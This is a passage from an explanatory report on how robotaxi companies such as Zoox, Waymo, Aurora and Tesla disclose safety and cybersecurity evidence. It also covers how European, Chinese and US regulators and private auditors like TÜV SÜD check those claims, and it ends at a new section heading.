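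Attacks are difficult to include in such a total. Zoox allows for mistakes by its remote staff and faults in their tools, which it can estimate from tests and experience, but it has no comparable way to estimate how many attacks to expect per million miles. Leaving attacks out has the same effect on the total as assuming there will be none. A separate pass-or-fail condition for security would avoid this problem. Zoox may already have one, but its article does not describe it.

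Zoox's adversarial testing is stronger on traffic. Its simulations use optimisation to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then generate variations on them. Staff weight the results by how often the fleet meets such conditions. The method resembles the algorithmic opponents that academic researchers use, although Zoox describes it as a way to measure risk, not to train the software. A separate collision checker, with its own perception software, can overrule the main system's planned path.

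Zoox withholds the most important figures. It says its vehicles must be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) points out that the company does not define "significantly" or give its current estimate for the fleet.

Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to count, but it cannot be true of deaths. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is about one per million miles (3 ÷ 3 million). American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the fleet's true rate could be about 80 times theirs even with no deaths in 3 million miles. Zoox therefore has to rely almost entirely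 on simulations and calculations to predict deaths.

A recall gave the public more specific information about a failure. In July 2026, Zoox told NHTSA that its software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). The recall covered all 105 robotaxis in its fleet, after one drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Zoox published its framework less than a month later. The company's simulations and track tests had missed the smoke problem, and explaining how that happened would have been a good test of the framework.

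### Tesla, Nuro and Pony.ai

For years, Tesla has published the number of miles its customers drive per crash while using Autopilot. Those customers are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures are weak evidence about a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. They provide no evidence about security, and the most useful public information on how well Teslas resist attack comes from the hacking contests and bug reports described earlier.

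Nuro's 2018 self-assessment covered a small delivery vehicle with no driver or passengers. Nuro argued in part that such a vehicle could prioritize the safety of people outside it. That argument no longer applies because Nuro now supplies its driving system for vehicles that carry passengers. Nuro's 2026 letter to Senator Markey is more relevant to security but contains no test results.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, is listed on Nasdaq, so American securities rules require it to describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees them. This information is for investors and covers the whole company, including its office computers. The rules do not require Pony.ai to say whether anyone has tried to hack its cars, or what they found.

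### How the disclosures compare

The table covers Waymo's 2020 reports and later papers, Aurora's 2025 report and Zoox's article on its framework. For contrast, the last column shows what the Pwn2Own contest organisers publish about Tesla.

| | Waymo | Aurora | Zoox | Tesla at Pwn2Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security method | Threat modelling, risk assessment, software review | TARA, external assessments | None | Timed attacks on car components |
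| Security standard or guidance | NHTSA, Auto-ISAC | ISO/SAE 21434, NIST, NHTSA | None | Contest rules |
| Outside security tester named | No | No | No | Yes |
| Security test result | No | No | No | Yes |
| Security failure disclosed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Method for worst-case traffic | Fixed set of dangerous encounters | Variations on simulated encounters | Search for likely collisions | Not tested |

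NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on building secure systems.

Aurora's report is the most informative of the three on security because it explains which controls protect which part of the service. A tester could design experiments from most of those descriptions.

Waymo is much more open about driving than about security. In its collision avoidance paper, Waymo disclosed how many simulated collisions its existing tests had failed to cover, an unflattering figure that made the rest of the paper more believable. It has published nothing similar about its security tests, such as the share of flaws that its own staff missed and outside testers found.

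### Can companies publish results without helping attackers?

Companies have three main reasons for withholding information. The first is that no agreed measures exist, which is Waymo's stated reason for leaving targets out of its criteria paper. The second is competition. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Zoox asked NHTSA to treat a file from an investigation as confidential business information, and NHTSA published the company's application for an exemption from vehicle standards with redactions Zoox had requested. The third is that details could help attackers.

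Publishing security information can help attackers, but the risk depends on which details are published. Nobody should publish an unrepaired flaw in a robotaxi, or a map of the network that leads to its brakes. The danger is much smaller once the company has repaired the flaw in every car. The Zero Day Initiative published the conditions for the attack on Tesla's tyre-sensor receiver after Tesla had fixed the flaw. Developers also accept some risk when the benefit is clear, as when they tell first responders how to disable a car in a guide that a prankster could also read.

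A summary of a security test could be useful without any technical detail. For example, a company could write, "An outside company spent 120 working days attacking our current vehicle and its servers, with access to the source code. It found 21 flaws, three of them serious. We repaired those three within 30 days, and the testers could not repeat the attacks." An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, and a competitor would learn only that the company tests its cars, which is not a trade secret.

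The best objection is that such figures could put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that reports 21 flaws looks worse than one that reports none, even if the second hired a cheap tester for a week. Publishing the number of working days, the parts tested and the tester's name would reduce this problem but not remove it, because companies could still choose lenient testers. The figures would be fairest if every operator had to report them in the same form.

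Waymo's argument about agreed measures also has some force. If Zoox and Waymo both published predicted injury rates, many people would compare the rates directly, although the companies use different simulators and assumptions. But each company could publish its own predictions alongside what later happened. Zoox already makes this comparison internally. If it published a prediction of 10 minor collisions in the next million miles and then had 25, readers would know how far to trust its other estimates.

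A company could also prove that it had not changed a secret target. Before testing a release, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the document containing its targets. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The company could add random text to the document to stop anyone from working out the targets by guessing. When it released the document a year or two later, anyone could recompute the hash and check that the targets had not changed.

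## What regulators require and check

Regulators can demand the security test results that companies keep from the public. In Europe and China, they examine the security of a new vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal vehicle safety standard covers cybersecurity.

### Approval under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 applies in the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries that have adopted it. Since July 2024, new cars, buses, vans and trucks have had to meet it before going on the road in the EU, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

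*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, divides approval into two steps. The authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, rating and treating risks from development until the last vehicle is out of use. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), published by Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, has a separate procedure for each step.

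The manufacturer does most of the work, as the table shows. The authority can appoint a testing company, called a technical service, to do the authority's share.

| Stage | Manufacturer | Authority or technical service |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Describes its processes and signs a declaration | Audits them and issues a certificate for up to three years |
| Risk assessment | Rates the risks to the vehicle type, including those from suppliers | Checks the documents |
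| Testing | Tests its own protections and hands over the results | Tests a sample of those protections on a vehicle |
| After approval | Watches for attacks and reports at least once a year | Checks the reports and can withdraw the certificate |

The authority's tests are meant only to confirm that the vehicle has the protections the manufacturer documented. For example, if the manufacturer states that the car rejects unsigned updates, a tester can try to install one. The regulation does not require testers to look for undocumented flaws, and it sets no minimum number of days for testing.

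The manufacturer's own risk ratings also influence what gets tested, because the sample has to concentrate on high risks. If a manufacturer did not consider malicious employees when rating the risk of a forged remote-assistance suggestion, it would rate that risk low, and the threat would be less likely to be tested.

The regulation guards against this with a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider. The first is abuse of privileges by staff with server access. Others include an attack that shuts the servers down, false satellite-positioning signals and stolen keys for signing updates. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the whole list.

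The list includes servers, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out of its scope. But the authority has to test only a vehicle. Jason Hughes used a flaw in Tesla's server to move one of its cars. A European authority could read about that kind of risk in the manufacturer's documents without testing the server.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so it does not clearly cover deceptive road signs, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it.

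Robotaxi software changes often. A manufacturer must tell the approval authority about any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority then decides whether the existing approval still holds or more tests are necessary. Outsiders will probably test only a few of the software versions used to carry passengers.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval and they must manage the risks from their suppliers. This is awkward for a company like Waymo, which fits its driving system to cars that other companies build. One company would have to take responsibility for the finished vehicle, including the connections between the two companies' systems.

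A manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. To discourage this, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database before it grants its first approval, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. The database is not open to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell which authorities are strict.

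An approved car can still have serious flaws. Teslas sold in the EU need approval, yet a team took over a Tesla infotainment system at the 2026 Pwn2Own contest. The contest unit may not have run European software, but Tesla probably uses much of the same code everywhere.

### Driverless vehicles in the EU and China

The EU adopted a separate regulation for driverless vehicles, 2022/1426, in August 2022. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety argument, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The regulation initially allowed manufacturers to produce only up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. National governments still decide where a driverless service may operate.

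This regulation relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. Its own driving tests cover hazards such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. A vehicle could pass all of them without being tested against a laser attack on its lidar.

China's mandatory vehicle security standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect for new vehicle types on 1 January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a security management system, but it also contains specific technical requirements and a test for each one. For example, testers try to install an altered software update and send forged or replayed remote commands to check that the car rejects them. They also look for serious flaws that have been public for at least six months and that the manufacturer has not dealt with.

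A fixed list of tests makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid an awkward one, and it lets the authorities compare vehicles. But the manufacturer also knows in advance what the testers will try, so a pass is weak evidence that the car would resist an attack that isn't on the list. Vehicle types approved before 2026 have until January 2028 to comply, so some Chinese robotaxis may be carrying passengers without having taken these tests.

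### American self-certification

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA, the U.S. federal vehicle safety regulator, sets performance requirements, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to. The requirements cover parts such as brakes, lamps and airbags, so a manufacturer can truthfully certify a vehicle without doing any security testing.

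NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends penetration tests by qualified people who did not help develop the product and who have strong incentives to find flaws. It also recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, false GPS signals, blinded cameras, and jamming or spoofing of lidar and radar. This is better advice on sensors than European manufacturers get from the threat list in Regulation 155. The guidance is voluntary, however, and companies do not have to tell NHTSA whether they followed it.

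NHTSA's legal power is mainly over defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it and must then repair the vehicles at no charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. In 2016 it said that a security flaw could count as a defect if it gave an intruder remote access to critical safety systems, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall after the Jeep hack had shown that a recall could be used to fix a security flaw, but it depended on two outside researchers finding the flaw.

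A 2021 NHTSA order also requires companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, often from journalists or the police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The reports help it spot trends and open investigations. In June 2025, the agency stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up.

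Security incidents can easily go unreported under this order because only a crash triggers the duty to report. If an intruder tracked every car in a fleet, or stopped a hundred of them without causing a collision, the company would not have to file a crash report. Even after a crash, the company might not realise that someone had tampered with the car.

### Federal proposals on safety cases

No federal law or rule in late 2026 requires a robotaxi company to submit a safety case before carrying passengers. Three proposals come close.

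In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed a national programme for ADS vehicles. Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and conformity to industry standards. The programme is not among the five lines of work the agency listed in July 2026.

A draft transport bill in the House of Representatives, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case for driverless commercial vehicles such as Aurora's trucks. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, lists what the safety case would have to contain, including an explanation of the manufacturer's validation testing and a cybersecurity plan. The list does not mention an outside security test, and a plan is easier to produce than evidence that the protections work. The firm says efforts in Congress appear to have stalled. Senator Markey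 has also pressed for federal rules on remote assistance.

The third effort is to develop the first federal performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards. The agency is also updating its 2017 guidance on automated vehicles, and named emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash as areas of focus. Cybersecurity was one of the twelve elements in the 2017 guidance but is not on this list, which may be incomplete.

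### What California and Texas require

States decide who may run a driverless service on their roads. Since 2018, California has required companies applying for a deployment permit to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. The state revised its driverless rules in 2026.

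The term "current industry standards" is broad enough that a company could cite ISO/SAE 21434, which requires it to manage risks but does not specify how difficult a car must be to break into. The state's DMV reviews the application and can ask questions, but it does not send testers to attack the vehicle. A company could lose its permit for signing a false certification, which is some deterrent, but the DMV would probably learn that it was false only after an attack or from a whistleblower.

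The DMV has acted firmly on publicly visible problems. For example, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents in work zones. An unrepaired flaw in an update server, however, produces no visible evidence until somebody exploits it.

Texas began to require state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, under a 2025 law. The company must state that its vehicles have a recording device, comply with federal law, and can both obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also have insurance and give the state a plan for first responders. The required statements do not mention cyber attacks. The statement about a minimal risk condition is relevant to an attack only if the vehicle detects that the attack has made it unsafe.

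### The rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department has a rule on vehicle security, but it restricts suppliers. The department worries that the Chinese or Russian government could force a company under its jurisdiction to collect data from American cars or interfere with them.

The US Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, which took effect in March 2025, covers the hardware and software that connect a passenger vehicle to the outside world, along with the software that drives it. From model year 2027, manufacturers may not sell vehicles in the United States with such software from companies that have a sufficient connection to China or Russia. The ban on connectivity hardware begins with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected vehicles in the country even if they build them there. Companies must examine their supply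 chains and send the department declarations that they comply.

The rule does not require anyone to take a car apart or try to hack it. It could remove a deliberate back door in a Chinese modem, which an ordinary penetration test might well miss, but it would not address an accidental flaw introduced by an American supplier. Synacktiv's attack on the Model 3 used a flaw in Tesla's own software, and a car that fully complies with the rule could have the same flaw.

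The rule also leaves out some hardware that matters to a robotaxi, such as lidar. The exclusion is defensible because a lidar with no wireless connection is harder to control from abroad, but somebody could still tamper with its software before delivery.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so it cannot meet all the federal standards. In August 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption from parts of eight of them, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. A public consultation on the application drew 120 comments. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported the approval at the end of July 2026. Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 of the vehicles a year for two years. It had 105 at the time of its July recall.

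To grant the exemption, NHTSA (2026) had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. That comparison could reasonably include security, because a Zoox passenger, unlike the driver of the hacked Jeep, has no controls to fall back on. A passenger in the back of a driverless Waymo is not much better off in practice.

NHTSA attached conditions that it can change as the service grows. According to Baker Donelson, Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, report its software releases, and send monthly figures on events such as disengagements and traffic citations. NHTSA can also order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent risk. If Zoox would stop the fleet with a single command, that command needs strong protection, because an intruder could use it to block streets across a city.

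Cybersecurity does not appear in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), in NHTSA's summary of its decision, or among the main conditions that Baker Donelson describes. NHTSA may have asked Zoox about it, but Zoox obtained redactions in its application and in its answers to the agency's questions, so the public cannot see any such answers or whether anyone checked them.

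In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) granted an earlier, more detailed exemption that let Zoox carry passengers without charging them, under 28 conditions. One condition is entirely blacked out, and none of the readable ones mentions cyber attacks. The closest required Zoox to report each month every time a vehicle lost its connection to the operations centre for more than 15 seconds. Those reports would include connections lost to jamming, but also those lost to ordinary gaps in mobile coverage. NHTSA could also inspect the vehicles on request, which might have allowed a security test.

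The letter also allowed "remote driving" for short tasks such as recovering a stranded vehicle, although Zoox told Senator Markey that it does not drive its vehicles remotely. Both may be true, because the letter describes staff travelling to the vehicle and taking control there. Either way, Zoox has a tool that moves the car without the ADS, and a penetration test should include it.

The letter also barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke. The recall eleven months later showed that their software might not detect it. NHTSA's limit was sensible, but showing that the cars could comply with it would have required a test with smoke.

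### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla did not ask for an exemption. It certified that the vehicle met every standard that applied to it, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data Tesla relied on, including how far Tesla depended on deciding that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls.

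*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked for permission. The contrast is fair for 2026, but Zoox also certified its own vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification in 2023. The 2025 letter required Zoox to cover up or remove any statement that its vehicles met all the standards.

The one-page document that opened the Cybercab investigation does not mention security. NHTSA is checking compliance with standards that do not cover it, so Tesla could prove that every part of its certification was correct without showing that the Cybercab would withstand an attack. The agency would have to use its defect powers to pursue a security flaw, and it would first need evidence that one existed.

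### Does an outsider attack the vehicle first?

The table compares the regimes on whether anyone outside the company has to try to attack a vehicle before it carries passengers.

| Regime | Security check before service | Does an outsider have to attack the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, including the EU | Audit, documents and sample tests | In part: testers check documented protections, which may involve attacks |
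| China's GB 44495-2024 | Audit and a fixed set of tests | Yes, with attacks from a known list |
| US federal vehicle standards | None | No |
| California | Company's own certification | No |
| Texas | None specific to security | No |
| US Commerce Department rule | Companies' declarations about suppliers | No |

China has the clearest requirement, but Regulation 155, as written, covers a wider range of threats. Neither requires testing that imitates a serious attacker, who would spend months looking for any route into the vehicle, including through the company's servers and staff.

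There is a reasonable case for the American approach. Attack methods change faster than regulations, and a government test can become a formality that companies learn to pass. A company that faces recalls and lawsuits has good reason to find its own flaws, and independent researchers can report the ones it misses.

That argument works better for private cars than for robotaxis. Researchers found the Jeep's flaws because they could obtain a Jeep and take it apart. Waymo does not sell its cars and excludes them from its bounty programme, so American regulators are relying on outside researchers in the part of the industry those researchers can access least.

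NHTSA could fix part of this without a new law, because it can already set and change the conditions of Zoox's exemption. It could require an outside penetration test of the vehicles and servers before letting the service expand. This requirement would not affect Waymo, whose cars still have steering wheels and pedals and so do not need an exemption.

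## What outside auditors and critics have found

American regulators do not try to break into driverless cars before they carry passengers, so developers often cite private auditors instead. An audit can be anything from a few interviews to a year of testing. Four questions help to judge what one is worth:

- What did the assessor examine?
- Who chose and paid the assessor?
- What access did the assessor have?
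- What did anybody publish afterwards?

The German company TÜV SÜD is the assessor that comes up most often. It has reviewed three parts of Waymo's operation and has also worked for Aurora, Motional and Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In 2024 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its first-responder programme, which trains police and firefighters and develops how Waymo's cars behave around them. TÜV SÜD compared the programme with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International. TÜV SÜD staff also took part in closed-course tests in which Waymo's cars had to recognise an officer's instructions and deal with an active accident scene.

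Waymo announced two more audits in November 2025, after several months of work. For the first, TÜV SÜD read the company's policies on how to write safety claims, support them with evidence and manage the whole safety case, then interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. It compared its findings with an AVSC best practice and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases. The second audit covered the training and working practices of remote assistance staff and included a site visit of several days.

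These were mainly audits of process. Someone auditing a safety case might check that the claim "the car rejects unsafe paths" has evidence attached and that a second person reviewed it, whereas someone testing the vehicle would send it a thousand unsafe paths and count how many it followed. A process audit is still useful, because a company with no procedure for finding mistakes will probably miss many of them. But staff can follow a good procedure and still overlook a threat nobody thought of.

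In December, soon after the 2025 announcement, the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants and its first-responder line. In January, an assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence of how a service will cope with unusual events, which an attacker can cause deliberately. The incidents don't show that TÜV SÜD was careless, since the AVSC guidance may not require a company to prepare for a citywide surge in requests.

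Waymo presumably chose TÜV SÜD and paid for the work, which is normal. Carmakers also pay the companies that test their vehicles for European approval, but a public authority appoints those companies and makes the final decision.

The industry also wrote much of the guidance. The *AVSC Publication Summary* (2023) describes the group's best practices as a product of collaboration among its members. Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" in defining remote assistance for the AVSC, and Waymo says it spent years informing the industry's best practices. The people who run these services should help write the guidance because they know a lot about them, but members are unlikely to agree on a requirement that most of them would fail.

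Neither Waymo nor TÜV SÜD appears to have published any of the three audit reports. The public has only Waymo's announcements, which include approving quotations from a TÜV SÜD director but don't list any problems. Auditors who spend months at a company usually find something to correct. Knowing what they found and how quickly Waymo fixed it would be more informative than knowing that Waymo passed.

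### Did the remote assistance audit include cybersecurity?

In its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo cited "an independent audit of our RA [remote assistance] program, which included cybersecurity". The last three words could describe either the audit or the programme, but most readers would take them to mean that the auditor, TÜV SÜD, had examined cybersecurity.

Little in the public record supports that reading. The letter links to the November announcement, which does not mention cybersecurity. Later in the letter, Waymo describes in more detail what TÜV SÜD examined, listing training, daily operations, and whether the staff's work counted as remote assistance or remote driving, but not security.

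The guidance that TÜV SÜD used is also mainly about topics other than security. AVSC's (2023) summary of the 25-page document lists the tasks of remote assistance, how it differs from remote driving, training, the events that prompt a request, and the data a car might send. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* covers the same topics. The full document may contain some security advice, but it is evidently not a security standard.

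When TÜV SÜD examines security for other clients, it lists security as part of the work. For example, it described cybersecurity checks under ISO/SAE 21434 as part of its work for Vay, a German company whose staff drive cars remotely. Vay had identified the link between the car and the remote driver as critical.

The most likely explanation is that TÜV SÜD saw some of Waymo's security rules in use during the site visit, such as badge checks and the ban on personal devices. That would make Waymo's statement true in a narrow sense, but it would not show whether an intruder could forge a message to a car. There is no public evidence that TÜV SÜD tried to forge one. Waymo could clarify what the audit covered by publishing the page of the report that sets out its scope.

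### Tesla's ISO/SAE 21434 certificate

Tesla told Senator Markey that it designs, builds and maintains all its vehicles, including its robotaxis, under a security framework certified to ISO/SAE 21434. Certificates for this standard can cover either a management system or a product, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO/SAE 21434 Certification*. The word "framework" suggests that Tesla's certificate covers a management system. For that type, an auditor checks the company's procedures and does not have to hack a car.

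Tesla does not appear to have published the certificate or named the company that issued it. Other companies are more open. Applus+ IDIADA (2025) certified the management system of TTControl, an Austrian maker of vehicle electronics, and TTControl put the certificate online. The one-page certificate names the lead auditor, records an on-site audit, and gives an expiry date and a code for checking its validity. Awan (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had certified Applied Intuition, which makes software for vehicles. Publishing such details would not help anyone attack a Tesla.

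A product with this kind of certificate can still have serious flaws, such as the infotainment flaws shown at the 2026 Pwn2Own contest. Tesla also told Markey that its vehicles comply with the applicable cybersecurity regulations wherever it operates. That assurance carries some weight in Europe but very little in Austin, where few such regulations apply.

Tesla has a second certificate that could matter more for its servers. In its annual report for 2024, Tesla (2025) said that its information security management system was certified to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for protecting a company's information, and that it regularly hired outside auditors and consultants. ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover servers. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit could include the servers that direct robotaxis, but Tesla does not make clear whether its audit did.

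The rules for outside researchers in Tesla's *Product Security* probably do more for security than either certificate. Tesla promises not to sue approved researchers who follow the rules and lets them work on registered cars. They may test the security mechanisms of the infotainment and gateway software, control units that Tesla developed, and its energy products. Research on deceiving the sensors is probably outside these rules, because a sticker that makes a camera misread a sign does not defeat a security mechanism in the ordinary sense.

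### Reviews of other developers

TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024. The auditors read policies and interviewed staff, including the chief executive, according to Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* (2024), which reprints the company's announcement. They praised Aurora for making its safety organisation independent of other departments.

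Motional says it gave an outside auditor deeper access, with TÜV SÜD spending 18 months examining its system designs, test results, training and staff qualifications before endorsing driverless operation in 2020 (Motional, 2022). Motional said it would also use TÜV SÜD's cybersecurity expertise for its next robotaxi, based on the Hyundai IONIQ 5. This is the clearest case of a robotaxi company asking an outsider to examine the security of a particular vehicle, but the 2022 announcement describes planned work, so it doesn't show what TÜV SÜD found.

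Zoox and Nuro did not name an outside security audit in their letters to Markey. In China, WeRide (2023) received an ISO/SAE 21434 certificate from the certification company TÜV NORD. WeRide said the certificate showed that it could provide secure products, but the certificate covers the company's cybersecurity management. Baidu Apollo (2025) announced that another company, SGS, had certified a piece of software to the strictest level of ISO 26262, a standard that covers accidental electronic faults rather than attacks.

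| Review | What the assessor examined | Access described | Cybersecurity in the announced scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, first responders, 2024 | Programme and some car behaviour | Took part in track tests | No |
| Waymo, safety case, 2025 | Process for building and managing it | Policies and interviews | No |
| Waymo, remote assistance, 2025 | Training and working practices | Site visit of several days | No, though Waymo later implied it |
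| Aurora, 2024 | Safety management system | Policies and interviews | No |
| Motional, 2020 | Readiness for driverless operation | Designs, test results and training | Not stated |
| Motional, from 2022 | IONIQ 5 robotaxi | Processes, designs and data | Yes, as planned work |
| Tesla, date not given | Security framework | Not stated | Yes |
| WeRide, 2023 | Cybersecurity management | Not stated | Yes |

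Every completed review in the table favored the company. So did an earlier one, in which TÜV SÜD found that Argo AI's procedures for choosing and training test drivers (2021) met industry best practices and sometimes exceeded them. This record is less reassuring than it looks because the companies decide what to announce. The public might have seen the same announcements even if TÜV SÜD had failed one in three of its clients.

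### What investigators found at Cruise

A company can also hire an outside investigator and publish unfavorable findings. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

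Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering company Exponent to examine the car. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and collected more than 200,000 documents, including private messages between staff. Exponent had the car's data. Cruise published both reports, with some redactions, in January 2024.

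Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out a fallback that engineers had designed to make it safer. This matters for security because Aurora's trucks also pull over when they detect a serious intrusion. Testers should check what happens when a truck does this at a bad moment, such as when somebody is lying next to it.

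Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. It did not find that they intended to deceive the regulators.

Other accounts are harsher. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, writes that Cruise neither showed nor mentioned the dragging when it shared its video, and cites the case as an example of a company that was "at best, sloppy" with safety data. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The firm Cruise had hired strongly criticized its management but judged its honesty less harshly than prosecutors did.

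Smith also describes a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. For years Tesla said it did not have key data about the crash. An independent computer expert then recovered the data from a part of the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers.

Investigators in the Cruise reviews and the Tesla lawsuit learned far more than anyone could from the companies' policies, because they had the data from a particular failure. Neither case was about hacking. A similar investigation of a security incident would need server logs, login records and the software running at the time.

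### Are average crash rates enough?

Waymo's main answer to its critics is its crash record. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that Waymo's cars have a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers over the same distance, and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re estimated 92% fewer injury claims over Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles. These results are impressive, and unlike process audits, they measure what happened on the road.

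Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that better average safety is necessary but not sufficient. They raise several objections, some of which have held up better than others.

Robotaxis are hard to compare fairly with human drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi also has better brakes and airbags than the average American car, which is about 12 years old, so some of its safety advantage may come from the vehicle rather than the software. Waymo has dealt with much of this. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road, and the Swiss Re study included human-driven cars with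 modern driver assistance.

Another objection is that companies had driven too little to support any claim about deaths. Koopman and Widen used a human rate of one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. In February 2026, Peña reported that Waymo had driven nearly 200 million. If, hypothetically, nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper limit would be one death per 67 million miles (200 million ÷ 3), not quite low enough to prove that Waymo beats the human rate. Waymo was then driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it has probably passed 350 million by now. With no deaths, that distance would give a limit of one per 117 million. The objection is getting weaker, although Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles.

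Koopman and Widen also point out that a good average can hide harm to a particular group. In 2024 they imagined a fleet that halves the number of deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Waymo has since recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, though pedestrians as a whole appear to be much safer around its cars, according to Peña's figures.

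The most important objection for security is that a whole fleet can fail at once, whereas forecasts from past crashes usually assume that failures are independent. Koopman and Widen warned that a bad software update, a large power cut or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of cars at once, and the San Francisco blackout later showed that they were right about power cuts. They were writing about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose human drivers would injure 500 people over the distance a fleet covers in a year, and the fleet injures 100, preventing 400 injuries. A malicious update that caused one injury for every ten cars in Waymo's fleet of 4,488 would injure about 450 people and cancel the year's benefit.

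Koopman and Widen list six conditions that an acceptably safe vehicle should meet. Cybersecurity is not one of them, though their condition that developers follow industry standards could cover it.

Koopman also called the AVSC guidance on remote assistance "both useful and timely". He told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help are not a safety problem in themselves, and that the danger is a car failing to ask for help when it should. The school bus case in Austin shows that a wrong answer from a remote assistant can be dangerous too. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published a best practice on training remote assistants and assessing their performance. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo predates it, so a repeat audit would be worthwhile.

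### Trust and hackers

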